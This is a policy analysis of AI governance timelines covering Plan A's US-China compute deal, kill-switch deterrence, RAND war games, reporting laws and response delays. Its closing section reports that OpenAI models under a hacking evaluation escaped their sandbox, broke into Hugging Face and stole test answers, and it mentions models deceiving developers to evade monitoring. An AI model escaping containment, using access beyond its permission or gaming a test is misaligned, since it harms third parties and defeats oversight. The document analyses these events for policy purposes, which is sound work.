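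Someone testing the three-year licensing agency might begin with Congress passing the law in December 2026. Frontier developers would then know that they will need licences from the end of 2029, and they would have an incentive to finish their riskiest training before the agency opens. If they did, the law would bring forward the danger that Congress wanted to control. The toy model of the agency could not have shown this, because it spread arrival dates evenly and assumed that policy had no effect on them.

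### Faults that a story can expose

Writing out what would happen shows that some proposals have little content. Someone who calls for democratic, multinational development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) may find, when they try to write the story, that they have no idea who would build what. Other proposals rest on a poor analogy. Retraining workers displaced by AGI would follow what governments have done for workers displaced by earlier machines, but the story would reach a point where AGI can also do the jobs that people have retrained for. A plan to beat China to AGI may leave out what comes afterwards. The AI Futures Project quotes the essayist Gwern, who asks whether the United States, with a year's lead, would sabotage Chinese programmes, sell China the technology, or just enjoy the growth until China catches up.

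Asking about equilibrium helps catch a different mistake. People who propose an international AI agreement can easily forget that countries that would otherwise be racing will keep looking for ways out.

The group found a fault in its own work while writing a story in which the United States and China agree to pause before either has a superhuman AI programmer. A robust agreement would depend on technology for checking that the other side was complying, and much of that technology did not exist. The group therefore added a crash programme to an earlier part of the story to develop it. The method was useful here because it changed what the group thought a government should do first.

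One example, about liability, uses the plot of *AI 2027*. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is using a system called Agent-4 internally to speed up its AI research 50-fold. The company is unsure whether Agent-4 is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the aims its developers intended, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it carries on, but it gives up its lead if it shuts the system down. A strict liability law passed by Congress in 2026 would have made developers pay for harm even if they had been careful. It might have prevented some risky product launches, but it would not help with this dilemma.

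Liability can still help under other assumptions. In the story, takeoff is fast and the worst danger comes from a model the company has not released. If takeoff lasts ten years, or if the main danger is criminals misusing products, courts have time to award damages and companies have time to change their behaviour. The authors accept that someone who mainly fears misuse would write a different story. They object to people who expect a race and misaligned AI but still recommend liability.

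For measures that nobody expects to solve the whole problem, the group suggests a gentler test. The writer adds the measure to the future they think most likely. If the outcome stays the same, they look for a future in which the measure does matter, then ask how likely that future is and how much they had to change the original story to reach it. The aim is to find the conditions in which a policy is worth having, whereas robust decision making is used to find those in which it fails.

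The AI Futures Project concedes that the method has drawbacks. A story takes longer to read than a list of principles, and it does not show which details matter or how confident the author is about each. If the author glosses over the difficult parts, writing one can also make them more confident but no less confused. Perhaps the biggest risk is becoming too attached to one story. People rate an event as more likely when they can easily imagine it, and someone who has spent a year describing a future can imagine it very easily. Yet if a story has ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, the chance that everything happens as written is about 11%. The group therefore writes several scenarios with different starting conditions, and wants policies to work in many futures besides the author's favourite.

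### Plan A

The AI Futures Project tried to meet this standard itself in *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and better known by its subtitle, Plan A. The scenario describes what the group recommends, not what it predicts. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains the agreement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is fairly easy because only a few companies design them and a few factories make them. They then look for existing chips. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, and the countries can trace many of the rest through sales records. The group estimates that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips. Both countries then move their chips into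 licensed data centres, where the other side's inspectors can check that monitoring equipment is working. Alexander expects that equipment to take one or two years to get ready. Neither government has to trust the other, because large-scale cheating would be visible.

In August Daniel Kokotajlo described the data centres in more detail on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Some would only answer customers' requests, and these would stay as private as they are now. Limits on the connections between their chips would make them very inefficient for training new models. Research and training would happen in other data centres, and everything done there would be published, so that outside scientists could look for dangerous practices and rival companies could catch up.

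Development continues under the agreement, but more slowly. From the early 2030s both countries raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause when AIs roughly match the best human experts, and set large numbers of these AIs to work on alignment in guarded data centres, where they are confined. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

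The group does not want to go much slower because it doubts the agreement would last. Alexander gives the example of New START, the nuclear arms treaty between Russia and the United States. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The group also calculates that China would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion if it hid the remaining 1.5% of its chips and used them to develop dangerous AI. Better chips and algorithms will also eventually let people train dangerous AI on equipment too small to find.

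Plan A works less well if AI arrives earlier than it assumes. Larsen's median for superintelligence was 2030, which Kokotajlo considered rather late. In the story, little of importance happens until the winner of the 2028 presidential election makes a deal with China. That president takes office in January 2029, but the group forecast in November that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody slowed development. Unless takeoff were slow, it would be largely over by the time the negotiators tried to stop it. Starting work on the monitoring equipment now would help, but the deal would still have to wait for the new president.

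Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he had come to regret the plan's order of events for a different reason. He now thinks serious domestic regulation should come first, because it is easier to achieve and would make an agreement with China more likely. The authors had noticed the missing monitoring technology while writing, but they saw the problem with the order only after other people had read the plan.

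Plan A also exempts the American government from the test. Other countries follow their incentives, including incentives to cheat, but the American government makes only good decisions. Plan A states this openly, and the story can still show what a wise government might achieve. But it provides no evidence that an actual government would accept the plan or stick to it through several elections. By August, Kokotajlo put the chance of governments choosing Plan A at 18%.

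The plan gives China reasons to sign. Chinese leaders share some American fears about AI, and a country that is behind should welcome an agreement that leaves the two sides even. Friedman disputes this in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that China's leaders could understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI that they control themselves. Proving through inspections that both sides are keeping an agreement would not make them want one. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another critique, doubts that being about eight months behind would make a rising power accept such intrusive inspection. One of Plan A's authors replied that if China catches up, it will have less reason to want a deal but the United States will have more. That is true, but an agreement requires both countries to want it at the same time.

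### A later takeoff that runs faster

*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, makes an objection that applies even if everyone signs. Plan A pauses most progress in AI software just before a takeoff would begin, but lets the world keep building chips. The extra chips allow developers to run larger and more transparent models, which should help with safety. But they would also make a takeoff much faster if the agreement broke down. Davidson compares this to stopping a fire at the gates of a city and then filling the city with dry wood.

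The calculation needs only two numbers. In the plan, the world's computing power grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033, which makes 2.1 orders of magnitude, or roughly a hundredfold increase. One more year at that rate and six years at about 0.2 add a further 1.9, which is close to another hundredfold. The other number is how much each tenfold increase in computing power speeds up a takeoff. If it does so by a factor of *k*, then after *n* tenfold increases a takeoff that would have lasted a time *T* lasts

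*T* ÷ *k*ⁿ.

Forethought uses the plan's estimate that *k* is about 5. Kokotajlo gave a rougher figure of 3 on the Lawfare podcast. The table starts with a takeoff that would have lasted a year in 2030.

| Deal breaks down in | Computing power compared with 2030 | Length of takeoff if *k* = 5 | Length of takeoff if *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1× | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100× | 15 days | 41 days |
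| 2040 | 10,000× | 14 hours | 4.5 days |

A licensing agency that took a month to make each decision could make 12 during a one-year takeoff. It could make one during a 41-day takeoff and none in the other three cases where the deal has broken down.

The "14 hours" figure is too uncertain to treat as a forecast. The formula assumes that the same rule holds across a 10,000-fold increase in computing power, but some steps, such as an experiment that takes a week to produce a result, cannot go much faster however many chips a company owns. Small changes in the inputs also make a large difference. The plan gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year for the later growth in computing power, and with *k* at 5 the takeoff in 2040 would last from five hours to a day and a half. The direction of the effect is much less doubtful, and Kokotajlo accepts it.

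Forbidden algorithms accumulate along with computing power. Companies in Plan A may research new algorithms as long as they publish them, and governments then decide which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could start using all the forbidden ones at once. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to attempt a takeoff, and each might be tempted to go first because it feared that another was about to.

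A lower value of *k* would make a breakdown less frightening but hidden chips more dangerous, because the speed of a takeoff would depend less on the number of chips. If a takeoff would last a year with a given number of chips, a project with only 1.5% of them would need roughly 19 years at *k* = 5 and about seven at *k* = 3. Plan A therefore cannot reassure people about both dangers by changing this one estimate.

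How much the objection matters depends on what would happen without Plan A. Forethought observes that if a takeoff in 2030 were 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it a hundred times faster could hardly make things worse. But if a chip shortage would have prevented a fast takeoff, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, Plan A could supply the missing chips and create the danger it was meant to prevent.

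Invented numbers can illustrate how far apart these positions are. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 2% if the agreement holds. An optimist thinks the risk is 10% with no agreement and 50% if an agreement breaks down, so Plan A reduces the risk only if the agreement has more than an 83% chance of holding. A pessimist thinks the risk is 80% with no agreement and 90% after a breakdown, so even a 12% chance of holding is enough to justify supporting Plan A. The two could disagree about Plan A even if they agreed about every detail of the inspections.

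A policy can therefore lengthen the timeline while raising takeoff speed. This complicates the tests in robust decision making, at least as the licensing agency used them, because the agency treated the arrival date and takeoff speed as outside the government's control. Plan A changes both, so an analyst would have to calculate them separately for each policy and include futures in which the policy starts well and then collapses. Someone who scored proposals only by the years of delay they promised would give Plan A ten years and miss the risk of a faster takeoff.

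### Destroying the data centres

Plan A answers this objection with *mutually assured compute destruction*, which means making the new data centres easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. American chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving coded messages from China, and Chinese chips would need messages from the United States. If the agreement collapsed, each side could eliminate the other's new chips, and the world would return to roughly the computing power it had before.

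Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already proposed a related form of deterrence, in which countries would sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI. Plan A would build the means of sabotage into the data centres from the start. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the plan could go ahead without this safeguard, but would be riskier. He thinks frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway, and that using a built-in switch is less likely to start a world war.

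The first doubt is whether inspectors would discover a breach in time. If they take five days, they use up a third of a 15-day takeoff. The 14-hour takeoff in the table would be over before they noticed. Forethought adds that the country breaking the agreement could copy its best model out of the data centres before losing them, or send troops to defend them. Having more than two powers makes the agreement harder to enforce. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy them.

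Even a government that could act in time might choose not to. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to fire first and suffer retaliation. In Plan A, the same reluctance would protect a country that cheated. If the United States broke the agreement, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or keep its own and join the race. Destroying the data centres would not be enough, because factories full of robots could soon replace them. China would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. It would also end up further behind. In the plan, China has 20% of the world's computing power in 2040 and the United States has 35%, but China has only 8% of the older chips that both countries keep safely in storage, while the United States has 80%.

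Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but it would require trusting AI to attack most of the economy during the period Plan A sets aside for finding out whether AI can be trusted.

It may also be unclear whether anyone has broken the agreement. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that radar can detect a nuclear launch, while a dangerous step in AI research might be visible only to experts, who often disagree. The paper also raises the concern that a country might use the switches for other reasons, for example because its economy depends less on AI chips than its rival's does. And the plan has no procedure for settling ordinary disputes. In the story, when the two countries disagree about a new training method, their presidents threaten and shout at each other over the phone until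 they reach a compromise.

One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. He thought openness and mutual destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments had to muddle through everything else. That may be right while the agreement holds, but the people who would have to sign it will want to know what happens in the first serious quarrel. Scenario scrutiny was supposed to eliminate answers like "muddling through."

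If mutual destruction is unreliable, another way to reduce the danger is to limit chips and let software improve slowly. Forethought tentatively prefers to start this way, mainly because it is easier to reverse. A government that restricted chips could later build more, although this would take time, whereas one that allowed them and then lost confidence in the switches would have to persuade everyone to demolish extremely valuable property. Limiting chips may be less safe in other ways, because progress through software may push developers towards models whose reasoning people cannot read, while plenty of chips would let them use large models that reason in readable text. New algorithms are also easier to steal than data centres, so they could help secret projects. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, someone at Lightcone who had worked on Plan A for months favoured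 a similar variant, and thought that in many futures it could gain 15 to 30 years on its own.

### Exercises with live participants

Whoever writes a scenario decides what everyone does, and may unconsciously make it too easy for the plan to succeed. Kokotajlo would like policymakers to go further and hold war games, in which someone is assigned to make the plan fail. On the Lawfare podcast he gave the example of the Battle of Midway in 1942. In one Japanese rehearsal, the officer playing the Americans put his fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese fleet. The planners dismissed the result because they thought the Americans did not know the Japanese were coming, but the Americans did know, and they won the battle. A war game can expose a fatal assumption, but that only helps if the people in charge accept the result.

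RAND has run a series of Day After AGI exercises on a platform called Infinite Potential. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains the design. Ten to 16 people, chosen by RAND for their experience and knowledge, meet for two hours without having to prepare. In the runs the paper describes, they play the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. A facilitator, acting as the National Security Advisor, presents a crisis in two turns. The players discuss what it means, consider options from their imaginary staffs and recommend a response, while notetakers record the discussion. RAND then looks for themes that recur across groups that face the same crisis.

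RAND ran a scenario called Robot Insurgency four times, each beginning with a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in the game, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through the world's computer networks. Players recommended incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, so they badly wanted a quick way to identify the attacker.

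*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, a game that bears more directly on timelines. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion on achieving AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support. The players had to judge whether each claim was credible before they could decide what to do.

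The players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Players who thought the first country to build it would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it. These differences matter for any law that lets officials decide when to act. Policy C in the earlier example puts approval powers into law for the government to use if needed. Given the same evidence, one administration might use those powers a year earlier than another because it had shorter timelines.

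These results come from ten sessions with selected participants, and they show how such people reason, not which response would work. Smith and colleagues leave judgements about the best policies to later research with many more runs. In the design they describe, all participants play on the American side, so nobody plays a Chinese leader or a company director who might find a way round the recommendation. RAND also writes both turns in advance, so no decision in the first can prevent the crisis in the second. The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise gives participants different roles and goals, which makes it better at revealing how others might respond.

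The finding about time is also limited because players differed in other beliefs besides how long they thought they had, including how dangerous they considered AI. RAND could isolate the effect of time by giving some groups 12 months before AGI and others five years, while keeping the rest of the scenario the same.

Exercises like these are better at revealing what a government lacks. The players in Robot Insurgency wanted experts who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI, backup systems for essential infrastructure, and a plan for finding and shutting down infected machines. They wanted all of this in place before the attack, and they had about a week.

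## How long a safeguard takes to build and to act

A safeguard has a *set-up time*, from when it is proposed to when it works, and a *response time*, from an event to an effective action. The players in Robot Insurgency wanted expert teams and backup systems that would have taken far longer than a week to assemble. Even with the experts in place, the players could not have responded in time if identifying the attacker took a month.

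A safeguard has to be ready before advanced AI arrives and then act fast enough to keep up with the takeoff. Plan A's chips, which stop working unless they receive coded messages from a rival country, would take years to design and install but could then shut down almost at once. They would cope with a fast takeoff but not with an early arrival. An official whom worried developers can phone could start work within days, whatever the arrival date, but might need months to persuade a minister to act.

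In the toy model of the licensing agency, the agency takes three years to set up and six months to respond. Opening it sooner prevents some of the failures caused by advanced AI arriving early, but none of those caused by takeoffs shorter than six months.

### From an event to an action

A response has five steps: someone detects the event, someone reports it to the government, officials read the report and work out what it means, they decide what to do, and they act. Proposals tend to set a deadline only for reporting, which may be the shortest step. Suppose detection takes 60 days, reporting 3, reading 20, deciding 60 and acting 7, or 150 in total. Cutting the reporting deadline to one day would save two days, while halving the time for a decision would save 30.

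Evaluating a model can be slow even for specialists. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one model requires about 1,000 runs, which in theory take a day. In practice, the process takes at least one or two weeks because equipment breaks and people have to check whether the model cheated. In the spring, METR had no measurement for three recent models, including GPT-5.5. An office that needs two weeks per model can keep up with one new model a month. If a takeoff brings one every week, a queue forms and the response time grows with each new model.

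### How much changes during a delay

If a measure of capability doubles every *D* months and the response takes *L* months, the measure grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*).

The usual measure is METR's time horizon. METR's January 2026 revision gave a doubling time of about 4.3 months for models released since 2023, and in April the AI Futures Project used 4 months for Kokotajlo's forecast and 4.5 for Lifland's. METR has since estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. If time horizon growth has sped up equally, the doubling time *D* is now closer to 2 months, compared with the 1 month that represents a fast takeoff.

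| Response time | *D* = 4.3 | *D* = 4 | *D* = 2 | *D* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | × 1.08 | × 1.09 | × 1.19 | × 1.41 |
| 3 months | × 1.62 | × 1.68 | × 2.8 | × 8 |
| 9 months | × 4.3 | × 4.8 | × 23 | × 512 |

If capability doubles every four months, it grows by 9% during a 15-day response and 68% during a three-month one. If it doubles every month, it grows by 41% during the shorter response and reaches eight times its starting level during the longer one. To keep growth below a fraction *g*, designers must keep the response shorter than *D* × log₂(1 + *g*) months, where *D* is the doubling time in months. For growth of 25%, the limit is 39 days when *D* is 4 and about ten days when *D* is 1.

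These numbers describe the length of tasks, so a model with twice the time horizon is not twice as dangerous. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the answers. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier to achieve than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

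Danger may depend more on whether a model crosses a particular threshold, such as being able to break into a power grid unaided. If that ability will appear within the next six doublings, with every point equally likely, a three-month response has a one in eight chance of being too late when *D* is 4 and a one in two chance when *D* is 1. On this view, the risk rises with the number of doublings during the response, *L*/*D*, and much less steeply than in the table.

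The horizons are also hard to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, and horizons that double every four months would take over 14 months to grow that much. METR warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

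The formula needs only the doubling time, which seems to be more robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete METR's tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, and the bias this could cause remains untested.

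Even a robust benchmark trend may be the wrong one to use. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such extrapolations with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A constant ratio would cancel out of the formula, but Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, *D* is longer for real research and delays do less harm than the table implies.

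Extrapolation becomes less reliable over longer periods. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and by early March she thought that was much too conservative. If a 12-hour time horizon doubled every four months for ten years, it would reach tasks that take a person more than a million years. The formula is useful for responses that take weeks or months. For safeguards that take several years to set up, it makes more sense to ask whether they would be ready before AI reaches the relevant level.

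### How long set-up has taken

| Measure | Start | Working or in force | Set-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | Proposal, April 2021 | December 2027 (planned) | 6 years 7 months |
| US cyber incident reporting | Law passed, March 2022 | Not yet | Over 4½ years so far |
| New York's RAISE Act | Bill, March 2025 | January 2027 (planned) | 22 months |
| California's SB 53 | Bill, January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
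| British government model testing | Announcement, April 2023 | First results, May 2024 | 13 months |
| US government model testing | Announcement, November 2023 | First joint results, November 2024 | 12 months |

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules are evidence about the speed of lawmaking more than about frontier AI, because they cover uses such as sorting CVs and assessing loans. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and companies were supposed to meet these rules two years later. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay (Euronews, 2025). Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* explains that the technical standards and support companies needed were not ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

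Postponing the deadline took eight months. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the postponement took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The EU moved faster on general-purpose models, which matter more here. The duties for these models applied from August 2025, a little over four years after the Commission proposed the Act.

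A safeguard with a short reporting deadline can still take years to set up. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires operators of essential services to report serious incidents within 72 hours, but nobody has to do so yet because the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has not completed the rule that puts this into effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and had until October 2025 to finish it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026* (2025) reported the first postponement. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported in July 2026 that the target had moved to September, after a funding lapse delayed meetings with industry. Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported that the rule was still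 awaiting White House review on 10 November 2026.

Congress had allowed about three and a half of the four and a half years, so it would be unfair to blame the whole period on bureaucratic delay. The missed deadline had added 13 months by November.

People still disagree about which incidents companies should have to report. Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) lists four criteria, any one of which would make an incident reportable under CISA's proposed rule: a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability; a serious effect on safety and resilience; significant operational disruption; or significant third-party compromise. CISA asked industry to help refine the rule's scope but did not commit to narrowing it. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) expects similar trouble over the term "critical safety incident" in OpenAI's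 June proposal for a federal AI law. The office that receives the reports also needs staff, and in September CISA was only about to fill hundreds of critical vacancies (Geller, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, 2026).

California was quicker partly because SB 53 required less that was new. It makes large developers publish safety frameworks, which the biggest companies already did. For the same reason, Khan thinks transparency rules are the part of OpenAI's proposal that Congress could put into operation soonest. The 12 months also exclude work on an earlier frontier AI bill, which California's legislature took up in February 2024 and the governor vetoed. Counting from then almost doubles the set-up time.

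The British and American testing teams each produced results in about a year by relying on companies to cooperate voluntarily. When the British team's chair started in June 2023, the responsible department had one full-time frontier AI researcher. Khan writes that special hiring powers would let the American team, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recruit faster but would not close the gap between government and industry pay. CAISI's staff would also need security clearances and secure computers before they could test models against classified information. Three years looks optimistic for the imaginary licensing agency, which also needs a testing laboratory and binding rules.

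Some of these delays might be avoidable. OpenAI's proposal relies on private assessors whom CAISI would certify, but hardly any exist. Khan suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government staff could do the assessments themselves and start sooner. She also warns Congress against cancelling state AI laws before the federal replacement works. If it did, California's rules, which are already in force, could disappear years before anyone can carry out the federal evaluations.

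### Governments in a hurry

Governments sometimes act within days or weeks. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after one crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. In March 2020 the British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act, which ran to more than 300 pages, in six days. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine that December, 21 days after the company applied. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced controls on selling advanced chips to China, and some of the controls took effect the same day.

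Officials in all these cases already had most of what they needed, and much of it had been set up long before the emergency. The aviation regulator had the legal power to ground aircraft and engineers who understood them. The drug regulator had been able since 2004 to authorise products in an emergency, and it employed expert reviewers. The Commerce Department had licensing officers and a 2018 export law that exempted it from the public consultation most American rules require. British ministers lacked some of the powers they wanted, but civil servants had drafted an influenza pandemic bill several years earlier.

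The measured speed of these actions also depends on the starting date. The grounding came 135 days after an earlier 737 MAX crash, in Indonesia in October 2018. The regulator could act within hours of deciding, but it took months to decide. The chip controls started quickly, but the Commerce Department was slow to correct them. Within about a month Nvidia had a slightly weaker chip that it could legally sell to China, and the department took almost a year to announce rules that covered it.

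Legal powers are also of limited use without a way to measure the danger. In February 2020 American health officials had emergency powers but too few working coronavirus tests, because many of the kits they sent to state laboratories were faulty. Khan reports that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's progress in improving itself, so AI regulators could face a similar problem.

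The United States has already regulated AI quickly by using an old law. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to require developers of the largest models to report to the government, and the requirement was operating about three months later. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so a developer that first reached the reporting threshold that spring did not have to report under it.

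## Notifying the government of new systems and incidents

Notification is the least restrictive of the four safeguards because a developer can proceed after telling the government unless someone intervenes. A notice can cover a new model, the use of a model inside the company, or an incident. Even if a government learns about incidents promptly, it may not know about the models that could cause the next one.

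After President Trump revoked the federal reporting requirement in January 2025, several American states passed their own laws. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) share most of SB 53's definitions. Both take effect on 1 January 2027, although many of the Illinois duties begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In the EU, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice sets out the details.

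### What developers have to report

The state laws cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All of these developers must report incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework or send state officials summaries of the risks of using their models internally.

| Law | In force | New model | Internal use | Incident |
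|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Public report by the day of release | Summary every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Within 15 days of discovery |
| New York, RAISE | From January 2027 | Public report by the day of release | Summary every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that one has happened |
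| Illinois, SB 315 | From January 2027, partly 2028 | Public report by the day of release | Summary every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that one has happened |
| EU AI Act and code | Since August 2025 | Notice within two weeks of reaching a compute threshold | No separate notice | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states cut the deadline to 24 hours, and the developer must alert the appropriate authority, such as the police.

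State rules give the government little warning of new models. A developer must publish a report on a model before or when it deploys the model, but the laws define deployment as making the model available to someone outside the company. A company could therefore use a finished model for a year to speed up its own research without publishing anything about it. New York and Illinois will also require a disclosure statement from any large company that develops a frontier model there, but the statement lists the company's owners and contacts rather than its models.

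Under the EU's rule, notice can come much earlier. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes 10²⁵ operations or the company learns that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so this notice can arrive before training ends.

A state learns about a company's internal use of its own models mainly from the quarterly summaries. These cover "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use, so a company that does fewer assessments has less to report. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that such a rule encourages companies to skip assessments or make them less rigorous unless the law sets minimum requirements. California requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, which must explain how they assess internal use, but each developer writes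 its own framework.

The three states' reporting rules define a "critical safety incident" identically, and all but one of the categories require harm. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophe also counts, but a catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The category that requires no harm covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, but the deception must demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happen outside a test designed to produce it.

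The EU's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting incidents based on their severity. A company must send a first report within 2 days if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm.

### The Hugging Face incident

These rules had their first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and put the models in an isolated environment (OpenAI, 2026). The models escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the hacking test. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The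 OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved party's systems from start to finish on their own.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* give most of the dates, which come from the report OpenAI published in August.

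| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees models reaching the internet from their test environment |
| June | An alert fails to stop the evaluation |
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11–13 July | The attack peaks |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the breach affects its own data |
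| 19 July | One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own models did it |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI discovered that its models were responsible 12 days after the main attack began, and announced it a day later. If the incident had been reportable, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August and New York's 72-hour deadline on 23 July. The announcement came before both deadlines, so the main difference between the two laws would not have mattered.

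The delay in noticing mattered much more. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. As late as 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, the models found a new weakness in OpenAI's testing environment.

A duty to report the escape seen in late May could have helped. With a 15-day deadline, an outside office would have known by mid-June, at least three weeks before the main attack. But the office might still not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's own staff had the warning, the expertise and the power to halt the evaluation, and the evaluation continued.

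The government first heard about the attack from the victim, Hugging Face, which contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators therefore knew that an AI had broken into the company, but not whose AI it was. None of the state laws would have provided officials with a list of the hacking tests then under way. With that list, an official might have found the source by making a few phone calls, because there are only about five frontier developers.

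OpenAI later told law enforcement and other authorities about the incident, a spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg. But it probably had no legal duty to report under SB 53, the only one of the three state laws then in force. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the incident could only qualify under the category for deception. Arnold and Llerena find it arguable that the models deceived OpenAI, since they bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. But the models may just have used every available means to solve the task. The deception must also demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which would be even harder to show for a break-in with limited damage.

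California's AI law excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that evaluation was designed to make models hack. The state could have argued that the exclusion didn't apply, though the practical result may be the same.

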